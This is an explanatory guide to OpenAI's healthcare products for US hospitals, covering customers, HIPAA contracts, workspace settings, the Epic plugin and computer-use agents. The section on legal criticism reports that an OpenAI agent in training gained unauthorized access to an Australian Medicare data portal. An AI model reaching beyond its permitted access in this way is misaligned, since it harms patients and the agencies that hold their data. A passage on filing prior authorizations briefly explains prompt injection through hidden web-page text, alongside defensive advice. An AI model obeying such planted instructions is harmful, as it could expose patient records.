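# OpenAI for Healthcare: ChatGPT products for hospitals and clinicians

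## What OpenAI sells to hospitals and who has bought it

OpenAI for Healthcare is a set of products that OpenAI began selling to US hospitals on January 8, 2026. The main one is ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version of ChatGPT for whole organizations, which staff can use with patient data under contract. OpenAI named eight hospital systems as its first customers. Several of them already ran their own private chatbots, so it is hard to tell how much the new product has changed.

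HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, is the US law that governs how healthcare organizations and their suppliers handle patient information. The law firm Epstein Becker Green writes in *Health Care Without the Hospital* that HIPAA does not typically apply to apps that companies offer directly to consumers. Protected health information (PHI) is health information that HIPAA protects and that could be linked to a particular person. This includes a lab result with the patient's name on it, but not a question about the usual dose of a drug that doesn't refer to any patient.

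A business associate agreement (BAA) is the contract HIPAA requires before a supplier may handle PHI for a healthcare organization. A hospital needs one with OpenAI before its staff may type patient details into ChatGPT. An electronic health record (EHR) is the software that holds patients' charts, including notes, test results and medications. Epic is a leading US supplier of EHRs.

### Four products with similar names

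| Product | Who may use it | Price | BAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | Staff of a healthcare organization with a contract | Negotiated, on the basis of ChatGPT Enterprise | Yes, for the organization |
| OpenAI API | Developers and organizations building their own software | By usage | On application, for eligible customers |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | Individual verified US clinicians | Free | Yes, for the individual |
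| ChatGPT Health | US adults with a personal ChatGPT account | Part of the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans | No |

ChatGPT for Healthcare is the product a hospital buys for its clinical and non-clinical staff. OpenAI's sales team quotes the price, and the help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare*, explains only how billing works. The price starts from that of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's general product for large organizations, and varies with the hospital's size and needs. The contract includes one pool of credits that everyone in the workspace uses for advanced features, with no cap per person. A few departments with heavy use could therefore leave too few credits for everyone else, which is worth raising before signing.

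Other software sends requests to OpenAI's models through the API, so a hospital may already depend on the API without any contract with OpenAI. The launch post, *Introducing OpenAI for Healthcare* (2026), names Abridge, Ambience and EliseAI as firms that build on the API, for jobs such as writing up recorded visits and scheduling appointments.

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Clinicians on April 22, 2026, according to Ophthalmology Times. It is open to physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists. Joining requires a National Provider Identifier (the US identification number for healthcare providers) and a license that an outside firm can verify. The account offers cited medical search, help with documentation and credits toward continuing education, but it has no central administration or connection to Epic. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* help page permits PHI only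 if a BAA is in place and the clinician has the authority to sign it. An employed physician may not have that authority. Clinicians can open a free account even if their hospital already pays for ChatGPT for Healthcare, so a hospital that buys the workspace still needs a rule about free accounts.

ChatGPT Health is a separate feature for people asking about their own health. It is easy to confuse with the hospital products, which OpenAI announced a day later. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported that it opened with a waitlist. On July 23, OpenAI began releasing it to US adults generally (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Users can connect Apple Health data and their own medical records. OpenAI's help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, states that HIPAA does not apply, that there is no BAA, and that providers and insurers should look at ChatGPT for Healthcare instead.

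### What the hospital version adds

ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT Enterprise are more alike than their separate names suggest. OpenAI says both have access controls by role, audit logs and a choice of where data is stored. It singles out trusted clinical search as missing from ChatGPT Enterprise. This feature draws on peer-reviewed studies, clinical guidelines and public health sources, and its answers include the title, journal, authors and date of each source. Administrators can switch it on for everyone or only for chosen groups, such as clinicians. Users still have to check the cited sources themselves. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Healthcare* pointed out in January that the announcement left open whether anything would stop the tool from inventing sources.

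The package also connects to Microsoft SharePoint, Teams and Outlook, so its answers can reflect the hospital's own policies and care pathways (agreed steps for treating particular conditions). Staff can share templates for discharge summaries, patient letters and prior authorization (the insurer's approval that some care requires in advance). The IT department can link accounts to the hospital's login system and hold its own encryption keys. OpenAI has since added a read-only connection to Epic in September and, in November, computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by clicking and typing.

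Preparing discharge instructions can involve several of these features. OpenAI's product page shows a PDF visit summary beside a finished patient handout and, separately, a neurology care pathway stored in SharePoint. For a patient going home after a stroke, a nurse might open the hospital's shared template, which specifies plain language and headings for medicines, warning signs and follow-up. The nurse would then attach the visit summary, which is PHI, so the BAA must already be in force. Next, the nurse would ask ChatGPT to follow the stroke pathway, which it can find only if an administrator has connected SharePoint and the nurse has permission to read the file.

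The draft takes the medicines and appointments from the summary and the warning signs from the pathway. If the nurse is unsure about something, such as when the patient may drive again, trusted clinical search can supply a guideline. A clinician then compares each dose and date with the chart, corrects the sheet and enters it in the record. Because the draft reads fluently, it would be easy to miss that the visit summary left out a medicine or that some advice came from an old version of the pathway still in SharePoint.

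### The first eight customers

OpenAI said in January that eight organizations were already rolling out the product: HCA Healthcare, AdventHealth, Cedars-Sinai, Baylor Scott & White Health, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the cancer center Memorial Sloan Kettering, and two pediatric institutions, Boston Children's Hospital and Stanford Medicine Children's Health. The list does not show how widely each one uses the product, and much more detail is public about some of them than others.

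The clearest account of a hospital system using ChatGPT for a specific job is OpenAI's case study *AdventHealth advances whole-person care with OpenAI* (2026). AdventHealth, which has more than 50 hospitals in nine states, began with ChatGPT Enterprise and later moved to ChatGPT for Healthcare. The case study concentrates on utilization management, in which physician advisors review whether a patient's care meets set criteria. The advisor reads the chart, picks out the relevant facts, checks them against the criteria and writes a rationale, which often takes about 10 minutes in all. ChatGPT now summarizes the chart and drafts the rationale, and the physician makes the decision. Finance, HR and IT staff also use the product, mostly for drafting and summarizing. AdventHealth had them learn from colleagues in the same line of work rather than in large central courses, and it tracks messages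 per user per business day to measure adoption.

The case study's headline result is an 80% reduction in time spent on administrative tasks, but it gives no number of staff, baseline or sample, and it does not say which tasks the 80% covers. The only calculation in it that yields 80% is a hypothetical from AdventHealth's chief AI officer, Rob Purinton, about cutting a 10-minute task to two minutes. AdventHealth says it measures time from EHR timestamps rather than staff estimates, which is the right method, so better numbers may exist inside the organization. Becker's Hospital Review's *AdventHealth deploys ChatGPT for Healthcare* reports the result more broadly, as an 80% reduction in administrative work overall.

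Boston Children's has the most striking results, but they are the least clearly tied to ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI's *Boston Children's uses AI to unlock new diagnoses* (2026) reports more than 40 diagnoses of rare conditions that had gone unresolved, about 60,000 hours saved across more than 50 automations, and daily use of AI by over a third of employees. But the hospital has used AI for years. It opened a private chatbot in late 2023, and more than 1,000 employees, about a tenth of the workforce, used it within weeks, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Meet Boston Children's ChatGPT 'unicorn'*. The diagnoses came from a "co-pilot geneticist" that the hospital developed to combine genetic data, patients' symptoms and the medical literature. The case study doesn't attribute any of these results to ChatGPT for Healthcare or report how many unsolved cases the co-pilot was tried on.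 The hospital also values the saved hours at more than $7 million in "redeployed labor", or roughly $117 an hour, which looks high for work such as routing invoices. That figure describes staff time moved to other work, not money the hospital stopped spending.

UCSF has published the best rollout figures. Its notice to its own community, *Open AI's ChatGPT Enterprise*, scheduled access to begin on February 17, 2026 for more than 9,000 users of Versa Chat, the university's homegrown chatbot, and from February 23 for everyone else with a UCSF account. The 9,000 already used a chatbot, so the figure doesn't show new demand. According to a UCSF FAQ, ChatGPT Enterprise is meant to replace Versa Chat. Neither document uses the name ChatGPT for Healthcare, so it is unclear whether UCSF runs one workspace that OpenAI labels differently or two. UCSF Health is now also piloting the Epic connection.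 Its chief executive has spoken of that tool's "potential" to save time, but there is no measurement yet.

The figures for Cedars-Sinai all date from before the launch or concern its earlier system, so they show that its workforce was ready for a product like OpenAI's but don't measure that product's results. In December 2025, Cedars-Sinai reported in *Cedars-Sinai Strengthens AI Foundation, Accelerates Momentum* that its proprietary GPT platform had more than 6,000 users and that more than 1,000 employees had been trained in writing prompts. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cedars-Sinai trains more than 1,000 employees in AI* describes the platform as an internal, private version of ChatGPT and lists infection reporting, nursing documentation and medical coding as early uses.

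The launch post and the trade coverage of it give little more than the names of HCA Healthcare, Baylor Scott & White, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Stanford Medicine Children's, with no headcount, specific task or measured result for any of them. Becker's still listed Stanford Medicine Children's as a user in May, but the hospital is not among the seven "launch partners" at the foot of OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), published on September 1. OpenAI did not explain the omission, which alone is not evidence that the hospital has stopped using the product.

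At least one customer has joined since. Sheba Medical Center in Israel agreed in July 2026 to the first hospital-wide deployment outside the United States, as Jasmine Pennic (2026) reported in *Sheba Medical Center Partners with OpenAI*. The plan covers physicians, nurses, researchers and operational staff, with Sheba's own care protocols loaded into the workspace. The deployment has been announced, but no outcomes are available yet. CVS Health and Cigna have also worked with OpenAI since then, but to test computer-use agents, as Landi (2026) reported in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents*. Those tests should not count as a hospital deployment.

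### Why OpenAI sells it, and what else a hospital could buy

In its launch post, OpenAI argued that many clinicians rely on their own AI tools because their employers adopt AI too slowly, often due to regulation, and that hospitals would do better to supply a tool they can govern. AdventHealth's employees, for example, were experimenting with chatbots while formal policy still restricted them. In an American Medical Association survey cited in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*, 81% of physicians said they use AI professionally, but that includes tools that hospitals supply, so it does not show how much they use AI without permission. Since April, OpenAI has itself offered clinicians a free tool that they can sign up for without their employer.

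Most hospitals will probably consider Epic first among the alternatives, because many already have it. In Becker's Hospital Review's *'This isn't just hype'*, an article on Epic's AI plans, one physician leader argued that AI built into the record works on the patient's data, at the moment of care, on a screen the clinician already has open. Those plans include a note-writing tool developed with Microsoft. On purchasing, Chris Belmont, interim chief information officer at Tallahassee Memorial HealthCare, preferred keeping up with Epic's tools to "chasing spot solutions", in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems navigate Epic's growing AI portfolio*.

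Cedars-Sinai's chief information officer, Craig Kwiatkowski, took a similar position in late 2024, saying in Healthcare IT News' *Cedars-Sinai CIO's tips to ensure genAI is fair* that if Epic already supports a workflow, the hospital will typically use Epic's version. Just over a year later, Cedars-Sinai was on OpenAI's launch list. A hospital can evidently leave work inside the chart to Epic and buy a general assistant for the rest. OpenAI's September connection to Epic makes that division less clear, since ChatGPT can now read the chart and, in some deployments, appear inside it.

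Publishers of medical reference works compete on their sources. Wolters Kluwer's AI tool answers only from the company's own expert-written, peer-reviewed content, and the company says this eliminates hallucination (invented content). That is a strong claim, since a model can still misread a good source. Its chief medical officer, Peter Bonis, told Fierce Healthcare in January that it was uncertain whether OpenAI's applications would prove safe and effective over time. Bonis has a competing product to sell, but the two are no longer strict alternatives. By November, Wolters Kluwer's UpToDate Expert AI was among more than 20 new plugins for ChatGPT for Healthcare listed in *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT for Healthcare* (Pennic, 2026). Elsevier offers a similar tool built on journals and textbooks. Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare is the most similar competitor to OpenAI's product, and Banner Health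 in Phoenix was among its early adopters.

A hospital with enough technical staff can also run a model itself. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that ran an openly available model, Qwen3-235B, on its own servers and integrated it into Epic, so patient data never left the hospital. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened it to everyone. Over five months, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations, mostly to find information and draft documents. That is about three conversations per person per month, a modest rate for a tool built into the patient chart. None of OpenAI's eight first customers has published a comparable count for ChatGPT for Healthcare in the accounts above, and a prospective buyer would do well to ask them for that number first.

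## Setting up ChatGPT for patient data under HIPAA

OpenAI says its healthcare products "support" HIPAA compliance but does not call them compliant. The HIPAA Journal's *Is ChatGPT for Healthcare HIPAA Compliant?* also says the product is not compliant "out of the box". HIPAA regulates what organizations do with patient information, so no software can comply on a hospital's behalf. A hospital that has bought ChatGPT for Healthcare and signed the BAA could still violate HIPAA, for instance by sharing a project full of patient details with staff who have no reason to see them.

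There is no official certificate of HIPAA compliance. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, doesn't require organizations to certify their compliance (*Are we required to certify our organization's compliance with the standards?*). Hospitals must evaluate their own security periodically and may hire a firm to do it. But HHS endorses no private certification, so a "HIPAA certified" badge in a sales presentation is a private firm's opinion, and holding one doesn't prevent HHS from finding a violation later. In a separate answer, HHS says certification can't replace the contract between a hospital and its supplier.

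### Choosing a product and signing the contract

The first step is to pick a product that OpenAI allows for protected health information (PHI). In late November 2026, OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* listed ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Clinicians, ChatGPT Enterprise with a Regulated Workspace, and the API with special limits on data retention. It also listed versions of ChatGPT and the API for FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services. A Regulated Workspace is a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace where features unsuited to PHI are off by default. The Free, Plus, Pro and Business plans are not eligible.

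Hospitals that bought ChatGPT Enterprise some time ago should check which kind of workspace they have. OpenAI used to allow PHI in an ordinary Enterprise workspace if the BAA named the workspace and the customer turned off features unsuitable for PHI. The November list includes Enterprise only with a Regulated Workspace.

The contract is the Business Associate and Healthcare Addendum, which combines the BAA with further terms. A hospital arranges it for ChatGPT for Healthcare through OpenAI's sales team. The HIPAA Journal reports that OpenAI prepares these agreements case by case and shows them in advance only under a nondisclosure agreement. In June, API customers had to email OpenAI and wait for a review, but by November an administrator with an established history of API use could download the standard agreement and accept it online, according to OpenAI. Individual clinicians sign theirs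 in the ChatGPT settings.

A public version of OpenAI's addendum from November 2024 names only ChatGPT Enterprise, an API that retains no content, and any service OpenAI later designates in writing. OpenAI's *Service terms* also apply a customer's addendum to ChatGPT for Healthcare whenever PHI passes through it. A hospital signing today may get different terms, so the 2024 text is most useful as a list of clauses to look for.

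The clause on breaches requires OpenAI to report breaches, other forbidden uses of PHI and security incidents "promptly after discovery", but gives no number of days. The hospital, however, must tell affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering a breach, as Holland & Hart's *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* (2026) explains. It must also tell HHS within 60 days if the breach affects 500 people or more.

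The liability terms favor OpenAI. The 2024 addendum caps its total liability at the greater of $1 million or three times what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A hospital paying $500,000 a year could recover at most $1.5 million, or $15 per patient if a breach exposes 100,000 patients' records. The addendum sets no matching cap on the hospital's liability. Neither side owes the other indirect damages, such as lost revenue, unless it breaches either of two sections that consist almost entirely of the customer's duties. One clause in those sections binds both parties to the BAA, so a hospital's lawyer could argue that the exception applies to OpenAI too, and it would be better to settle that before signing.

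In return for these limited protections, the hospital promises to test the service for accuracy in its own uses, restrict healthcare work to qualified staff, train them on the addendum, and never present the output as written by a human. The last promise could be hard to keep for letters that a clinician signs after light editing. The hospital also promises that it has not agreed to any patient's request for limits on PHI that would affect OpenAI's use of it. Patients may ask a hospital to keep their information out of AI tools, and Holland & Hart note that the hospital can usually refuse but must honor any request it accepts. The hospital therefore has to check for such agreements before staff enter patient charts.

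OpenAI says on its help pages that it does not train models on content from ChatGPT for Healthcare or ChatGPT for Clinicians, and it has said that it doesn't train on business customers' data by default. The 2024 addendum limits how OpenAI may use PHI but has no clause on model training, so the hospital should make sure its main services agreement includes this promise.

### Configuring the workspace

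OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), posted on July 9, sets out the setup rules. The guide is part of the BAA, so its rules are contractual, and OpenAI may revise them. Its general section applies to every eligible product. A second section applies to the ChatGPT products, including ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Clinicians and Regulated Workspaces. Other sections apply to the API and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, when Codex runs on a user's own computer.

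The guide is easy to confuse with the March 27 edition, which is also titled *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) but excludes ChatGPT for Healthcare and Regulated Workspaces. The March 27 edition bars web search with PHI because queries might go to outside search companies. In the eligible workspaces, OpenAI uses only its own search index, and the BAA covers web search.

The July guide leaves most day-to-day security to the hospital:

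| Matter | What OpenAI provides | What the hospital must do |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Single sign-on for organizations | Configure it and decide who has access |
| Activity records | Audit logs, and a Compliance API for the hospital's own software | Monitor use with its own tools |
| Staff devices | No control over encryption, location or remote wiping | Secure and encrypt devices, which may hold unfinished messages |
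| Backup | Nothing specified in the guide | Keep copies and plan for emergency access |
| Support requests | Help with requests that contain no PHI | Remove PHI from text, screenshots and attachments |

Staff may not include PHI in support requests to OpenAI. This rule is probably the easiest to break by accident, because someone reporting a garbled chart summary would naturally send a screenshot that shows the patient's name. Staff also may not put PHI in profile names, email addresses or the workspace name. Hospitals may not create accounts for patients or their families.

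By default, OpenAI keeps ChatGPT conversations for the length of the services agreement. An administrator can set a shorter period, and users can delete their own chats. For Enterprise customers, deleted conversations leave OpenAI's systems within 30 days unless the law requires OpenAI to keep them, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). Under the 2024 addendum, OpenAI will certify at the end of the contract that it has returned or destroyed all PHI, but only if the hospital asks in writing.

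A short retention period also helps customers follow the rule against using the service to maintain PHI as part of a "designated record set", HIPAA's term for medical records, billing records and any other records used to make decisions about patients. Patients have a right to see these records and request changes to them. ChatGPT can draft a referral letter, but the final version belongs in the EHR. Holland & Hart write that drafts nobody saves or relies on clinically typically fall outside the set. A summary that a physician relies on but leaves in the chat is harder to classify, so the safest habit is to copy anything that influenced care into the chart.

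OpenAI offers hospitals their own encryption keys, but its help page gives no detail on what the keys protect. Such keys normally protect stored data, and the model still has to process a message unencrypted to answer it. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI described a future feature that would encrypt messages so that even the company could not read them. The hospital should ask which data its keys cover and what happens to that data if it withdraws them.

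Retention works differently in the API. In January, OpenAI (2026) required API customers handling PHI to use either Zero Data Retention, under which it keeps no content on eligible services, or Modified Abuse Monitoring, under which it does not log content to check for misuse. The July guide adds two looser settings. "Safety Retention" lets OpenAI log content that its automated checks flag as a possible violation. "Eyes Off" lets OpenAI keep content in its logs, but its staff may not read it unless the law requires it. OpenAI chooses the setting unless the customer negotiated separate terms. A hospital that buys software built on the API should ask the supplier which setting applies, because a BAA no longer implies that OpenAI stores nothing.

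### Deciding who gets which features

The BAA covers individual features rather than everything in an eligible product. OpenAI published the first list, *ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT Regulated Workspace Features* (2026), on launch day, and coverage had changed considerably by late November:

| Feature | January 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Covered | Shared memory covered; "improved memory" not covered |
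| Codex | Not covered | Covered on the user's computer and in the cloud |
| Agents that operate websites or software | Agent not covered | Windows computer use covered; cloud browser use not covered |
| Custom versions of ChatGPT (GPTs) | First-party only | Third-party GPTs allowed, but the BAA may not cover outside services they use |
| Tasks triggered by events in connected apps | Not on the list | Not covered |

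OpenAI's November page lists Codex in the cloud as a covered feature, but the July guide forbids using it with PHI. The page may simply be newer, and OpenAI reserves the right to extend coverage. Still, the guide is part of the contract, so a hospital should get written confirmation before relying on the page.

OpenAI turns uncovered features off by default. Administrators can enable them for chosen groups, but only for work without PHI. Because access is based on a person's role and doesn't restrict what they type, a nurse with access could still paste in a patient's details. The cleanest solution is to limit these features to people who never handle PHI, such as a marketing team.

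Two of the uncovered features could pick up PHI without anyone typing it into ChatGPT. Improved memory draws on a user's past chats, which for a clinician may contain many patient details. An event-triggered task might respond to an incoming email, and the hospital can't control what patients write. Features missing from both of OpenAI's November lists are not automatically covered, and the BAA doesn't cover early-access features.

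Under the July guide, a hospital should let members share with the whole workspace only if everyone in it is authorized to see the shared PHI. That condition is hard to meet in an organization like AdventHealth, where finance, HR and IT staff use the product as well as physician advisors.

### Example: filing a prior authorization

To file a prior authorization for staff on an insurer's website, an agent would open the site, enter the patient's name and diagnosis, attach records and submit the form. This involves PHI, so it matters how the agent does it.

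**On a Windows desktop,** the BAA covers OpenAI's part of the work. The November list includes local Codex and Windows computer use. Under the July guide, the workspace settings must also show local Codex as HIPAA-eligible, and the hospital has to ask its OpenAI account director to enable that. The BAA does not cover the insurer's website or what the software does on the hospital's own computer. The website is less of a concern because HIPAA also binds insurers and allows hospitals to send them PHI for payment. The hospital must secure the computer and keep Computer History turned off, because the BAA does not cover that feature.

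It is unclear whether computer use on a Mac is covered. The list mentions computer use only for Windows, so a hospital should assume the Mac version is not covered until OpenAI confirms otherwise.

The BAA does not cover tasks done in a cloud browser. OpenAI explicitly excludes browser use and network access when Work, the part of ChatGPT that carries out longer tasks, runs in the cloud. An administrator could enable these features for looking up an insurer's published criteria, but not for filing a real patient's request.

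**For the API,** the documents don't make clear whether the BAA covers computer use. The BAA covers the main channels for sending requests to OpenAI's models, provided the account has one of the retention settings described above. But OpenAI doesn't say which tools within those channels are covered, and it doesn't mention computer use. A developer could reasonably read the list as including or excluding it, so this also calls for written confirmation.

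HIPAA's "minimum necessary" rule applies on any route because prior authorization concerns payment, so the agent should get only the records the insurer needs, not the whole chart. In its January advice for the Agent feature, OpenAI warned of misused passwords and of prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page gives the model malicious instructions. It recommended limiting the agent to chosen sites and requiring a person to confirm important actions. For prior authorization, that means allowing only the insurer's site and having a staff member check the form before submission. If that is too much to set up, ChatGPT can draft the letter in an ordinary covered chat and a person can file it.

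### Training staff and monitoring use

OpenAI expects members to know the rules before they get access. The hardest rule to teach may be that members can use the same chatbot in one account but not in another. Holland & Hart describes a clinician who uses the hospital's version at work and later opens ChatGPT on a personal phone without logging in to the hospital account. The screen looks the same, but no BAA applies, and typing in PHI may be a breach even if the clinician meant no harm.

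Johns Hopkins notified 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded their data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026). Loma Linda University Health (2026) disclosed that someone accidentally uploaded a file of patient information to an outside AI platform in May, during an approved research study. Neither notice identified the tool as an OpenAI product.

Some hospitals add technical barriers. USA Health tells employees that when they use its computers, it blocks what appears to be PHI from going to unapproved services, including ChatGPT. This does not cover personal phones, so staff still need training. A hospital that adopts ChatGPT for Healthcare would also have to allow the approved workspace while still blocking personal accounts.

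Training should cover records that need more than a BAA. Psychotherapy notes kept apart from the medical record generally require the patient's specific authorization. Separate federal rules protect addiction treatment programs' patient records, and some states have their own requirements for AI. Staff also need to know whom to tell if they make a mistake, since the time limit for notifying patients starts running when the hospital discovers the breach.

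The hospital can monitor use through the audit logs and Compliance API, but someone has to review them. A reasonable start would be to check which groups have features that aren't covered, sample those groups' conversations for PHI, and compare the workspace settings with OpenAI's list every month. The list changed often enough in 2026 that an annual review would miss many changes.

### Legal criticism, court orders and breaches

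Lawyers' main criticism is that hospitals may assume a signed BAA is all they need. Holland & Hart call it necessary but not sufficient, a warning that applies to AI suppliers generally. OpenAI doesn't dispute this. It tells customers in the July guide that following the guide does not ensure compliance and that they are "solely responsible" for configuring the service to meet their HIPAA obligations. This describes the law fairly, but it leaves a lot of work for hospitals with few legal or IT staff.

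The New York Times' copyright lawsuit raised the concern that a court could force OpenAI to keep or hand over conversations. A 2025 order required OpenAI to preserve content from personal and Team accounts and from API customers without Zero Data Retention. According to OpenAI, the order did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API services with Zero Data Retention, and the duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, before ChatGPT for Healthcare existed. The order also did not apply to API customers who followed the 2024 addendum, which allowed PHI only with Zero Data Retention. OpenAI now permits looser retention settings, so a similar order could cover some healthcare data in the API.

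The newspaper later sought 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI said the sample contained only consumer conversations and that it was removing identifying details. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) also reported that the order did not cover business and API customers. The sample could still include patient details that a clinician had pasted into a personal account. In 2026, the news organizations asked the judge to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

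OpenAI also caused a breach at a public health agency in June 2026, when one of its agents gained unauthorized access to a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI said the model was for internal use only, was still in training and lacked the safeguards of its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). The agency that runs the portal did not hear about the breach until September. Australia's prime minister criticized the delay, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), and OpenAI apologized for both the breach and its response. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for some of that time, but a hospital negotiating its addendum still has good reason to replace "promptly" with a specific number of days.

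## Connecting patient records and letting agents act

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI released a connection that lets ChatGPT for Healthcare read patient charts in Epic, so clinicians no longer have to paste in or upload the details. In November it announced computer-use agents that can operate the electronic health record and insurers' websites. Unlike the Epic connection, which cannot change a chart, these agents can make changes if their account allows it, so a hospital should decide separately whether to use each.

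### How the Epic connection works

The connection is a plugin, an add-on that links ChatGPT to another system. Each hospital builds its own from OpenAI's template. The work falls to both the ChatGPT administrator and the hospital's Epic team, and OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* sets out the steps:

1. The hospital asks its OpenAI account team for two ID codes, one for a test copy of Epic and one for the live records.
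2. The Epic team uses the test code to find OpenAI's app in Epic's download catalog and request it. Once OpenAI approves the request, the team switches the app on and confirms which kinds of data it may read.
3. The administrator creates a plugin in ChatGPT's Admin Console, gives it a name such as "Epic Staging", and enters the web address of the test system's FHIR service. FHIR is a standard format for exchanging health records.
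4. The administrator chooses which roles may use the plugin and publishes it.
5. Testers log in with test accounts and try it on made-up patients. If it works, the hospital repeats the process for the live records under a different name.

In the fourth step, the "Workspace role" setting covers only people who have no custom role. If a hospital has created a role for ward nurses, the administrator must add that role separately or the nurses won't get access.

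After the plugin is published, each clinician still has to select "Connect" and sign in on the hospital's own Epic page. ChatGPT can then read only what that clinician is already allowed to read. The clinician can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit, identifying the patient by record number or full name. The number is safer, since two patients can share a name.

ChatGPT can read clinical notes, medications, conditions, encounters and lab results, depending on what the hospital has made available to the plugin. An answer such as "no recent imaging" could therefore mean that the patient had no recent scan, or that the plugin can't access scan reports.

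ChatGPT cites the parts of the chart that support its answers, according to OpenAI's launch post. A clinician can open the source and see whether ChatGPT misread a lab value or used an old medication list. The citations are much less help in catching omissions, because ChatGPT won't cite a note it overlooked.

The plugin cannot update the record, place orders, message patients or get around restrictions on a chart. Clinicians can still copy its text into the record, a risk discussed in MarketScale's *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare is getting wired into Epic*. An error pasted into a note becomes part of the chart, where the next clinician may rely on it and ChatGPT may later cite it.

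Pennic uses the name ChartGPT for the version that appears inside the Epic screen. The plugin also works in Codex, so the hospital has to resolve the conflict over PHI in cloud Codex before giving clinicians both the plugin and Codex.

UCSF Health is the only hospital that OpenAI names as a pilot for the Epic connection, and its frontline teams were still checking how well it worked when OpenAI announced it. The same post lists seven "launch partners" for ChatGPT for Healthcare as a whole, but doesn't establish that they use the Epic connection.

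### Public data without patient records

OpenAI released a second plugin, Healthcare Public Data, on the same day. It has no access to charts. It searches nine official sources, including PubMed for research, ClinicalTrials.gov for trials, DailyMed for drug labels, RxNorm for drug names and codes, and CMS Coverage for Medicare's coverage policies. Unlike trusted clinical search, it looks up particular records and versions. For example, a pharmacist could use it to find a drug's current label.

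The plugin has no separate charge, and individual clinicians with free accounts can also use it. After installing it, users individually connect whichever of the nine sources they want, according to OpenAI's help pages.

Physicians rated hundreds of answers drawn from five of these sources. According to MarketScale, citing Becker's, they rated accuracy "good" or better for 93.2% of answers from CMS Coverage, the lowest share of the five, and 98.6% of those from DailyMed, the highest. Because about one coverage answer in 15 fell short, staff preparing a prior authorization should read the policy itself before relying on ChatGPT's account of it.

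### What 99.1% safe means for answers from charts

OpenAI also had physicians judge answers that used connected patient records. The physicians gave 4,363 ratings across 27 clinical uses, including pre-visit review, medication review and handoff summaries, and rated 99.1% of responses safe. Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources* repeats these figures from OpenAI's announcement and does not report a second test.

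The remaining 0.9% is about 39 ratings. OpenAI doesn't say how serious those failures were, and they could range from a vague follow-up date to a missed allergy. It also doesn't say how many different answers were involved, and several physicians may have rated the same one.

It also gives no results for each use, and the overall figure is compatible with one use being much riskier than the rest. The 27 uses average about 162 ratings apiece. If the 39 failures were spread evenly, each use would have one or two. If they all fell in a single use of average size, such as medication review, nearly a quarter of its ratings would be something other than safe, though that extreme is unlikely.

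OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose the cases either, or whether the charts belonged to real patients. Real charts can run to hundreds of notes, with copied text and outdated medication lists. The post also leaves out whether the reviewers read the full chart or only ChatGPT's answer. A physician who sees only a summary can't tell that it omits a blood thinner. I would want that question answered first, because omissions are the error a busy clinician is least likely to catch.

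Bruce reported in *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (2026) that five health system technology leaders would trust the connection only under certain conditions. One of them was Craig Kwiatkowski of Cedars-Sinai, a launch partner.

MarketScale, which belongs to a marketing platform and relies on other outlets' reporting, offers hospitals a sensible list of checks. It suggests choosing two uses first and deciding in advance what error rate is acceptable for each. It also recommends testing unusual kinds of access, such as "break-glass" access, in which a clinician overrides a restriction on a chart in an emergency. The hospital needs to know whether ChatGPT can then read that chart and whether the audit log records it.

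A hospital could resolve much of the uncertainty left by OpenAI's figure with a small test of its own. For pre-visit summaries, it could take 100 past visits, have a clinician list the important facts from each full chart before seeing ChatGPT's summary, and then count the facts the summary missed. Even with no failures in 100 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

### How a computer-use agent handles an MRI request

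On November 16, OpenAI announced computer-use agents for healthcare, running on its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna models. They reach the record in a different way from the Epic plugin:

| | Epic plugin | Computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|
| Route into the record | Epic's data service | The screen, by clicking and typing |
| Can it change the chart? | No | Yes, if the account in use can |
| Other software | None | Insurers' websites and ordinary programs |
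| Individual clinicians' accounts | Not available | Available |

A clinician with a free ChatGPT for Clinicians account can't install the Epic plugin, but could in principle use an agent on the hospital's Epic screen. A hospital's rule on free accounts should cover this case explicitly.

OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) gives an example that begins with a patient's message and ends with a request for an insurer to authorize an MRI. The insurer often needs facts that are already in the patient's chart, but staff have to find them and retype them on the insurer's website.

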